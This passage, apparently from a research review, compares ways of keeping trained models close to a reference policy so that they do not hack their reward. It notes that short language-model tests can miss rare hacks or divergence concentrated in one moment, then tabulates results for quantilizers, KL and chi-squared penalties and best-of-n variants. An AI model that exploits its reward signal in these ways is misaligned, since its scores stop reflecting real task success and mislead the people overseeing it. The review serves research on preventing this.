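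Finally, most language-model tests use small models that give one short reply. These tests can't show whether small departures from the reference model add up over a long task, or whether an agent concentrates its divergence in one unusual moment. Like any small sample, they can also miss a rare hack that would outweigh all the other results.

### Head-to-head results

The table includes tests outside language models, and some that measured only accuracy or stability.

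| Study | Limit | Rival | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Quantilizer | Maximiser and plain imitation | Three simulated tasks | Beat the maximiser in all three, but imitation clearly in only one |
| Everitt and colleagues | Quantilizing agent | Q-learning | Grid with four good tiles | True reward of 0.67–0.77 against 0.01 |
| Huang, Block and colleagues | Chi-squared sampling rule | Best-of-n | Choosing among sampled answers | Well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better |
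| *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* | Hedged best-of-n | Plain best-of-n | Choosing among sampled answers | Hedged methods did better |
| *From Curiosity to Caution* | Best-of-n with a penalty on unusual answers | Plain best-of-n | GSM8K | Accuracy kept rising, while plain best-of-n declined |
| *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* | Softened best-of-n | No selection | Robot control | Safe completion rose eight or nine points from 43.8% |
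| Gao and colleagues | KL penalty | No penalty | Larger reward model as judge | Same gold reward at equal divergence |
| Fu and colleagues | KL coefficient of 0.1 | KL coefficient of 0.01 | 2-billion-parameter chat model | Lower proxy reward, higher win rate |
| Zhang and colleagues | Higher-order Rényi penalties | KL penalty | Heavy-tailed rewards | Avoided the decline seen under KL |
| Shah and colleagues | KL subtracted from the reward | GRPO's KL term in the loss | Mathematics | Accuracy 6% and 16% higher in relative terms |
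| Yue and colleagues | Weak KL penalty | No penalty | Mathematics | Similar accuracy, but fewer problems solved in 128 attempts |
| *Self-Aligned Reward* | KL penalty | No penalty | 1.7-billion-parameter model | Little difference in accuracy |
| *APO* | KL penalty | No penalty | Images and text | Slower learning, but better reasoning later |
| *Ring-Zero* | KL penalty | No penalty | Trillion-parameter model | Prevented collapse |
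| *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | KL penalty | No penalty | GSM8K with an AI judge, larger model | 55.5% correct against 1.9% |
| The same | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation | GSM8K with an AI judge, larger model | 55.5% correct against 67.8% |
| The same | KL penalty with resets | Fixed reference | Summaries, four models | Better for three, about equal for one |
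| Li and colleagues | KL penalty, $\beta = 0.3$ | No penalty | Multiplication, with hacks that each work on one problem | Accuracy of 0.821 against 0.978 |
| *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* | KL penalty on the prompt | Standard training | Three hackable tasks | Under 3% hacks against up to 100% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Occupancy limit | KL penalty on actions | Insulin simulator | True reward of −47.6 against −73.4 (thousands) |
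| The same | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty | Chatbot | True reward of 16.94 against 16.81 |
| Liu and colleagues | Penalty from the sharper bound | ORPO | Five environments | Similar true reward, better worst case |
| Huang, Zhan and colleagues | Chi-squared preference training | DPO | Summaries | 56.5% against 55.8% at the usual setting, 51.6% against 0.5% with a weak penalty and long training |
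| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Best divergence penalty | Reward repair | Four simulators | Repair did better |
| *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* | BCQ | Earlier offline algorithms | Atari | BCQ did best |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | Mask from a recent policy | No mask | Film reviews, no KL penalty | Both hacked the reward |
| Dai and colleagues | BSPO | PPO without a penalty | Chat, judged by GPT-4o | 61.5% wins over the starting model against 46.8% |
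| The same | BSPO | KL penalty | Chat, larger reward model as judge | KL runs over-optimised at smaller divergences |
| Pang and colleagues | Top-four token mask | GRPO without a mask | Mathematics | Average accuracy of 37.9% against 36.2% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | Vocabulary pruning with another correction | Uncorrected training | Mathematics | 26.55% above the rival's best result |
| Yoon and colleagues | CALIF | Strong KL penalty | Instructions a program can check | Constraints met on 28.8% of prompts against 23.0% |
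| Cohen and colleagues | KL budget of 20 nats | Untrained reference model | Simulated teaching | Judge preferred the trained teacher 11.3% of the time |
| Kalai and colleagues | Consensus sampling | Random choice of model | 30 image prompts | No hidden card numbers, against one in three |
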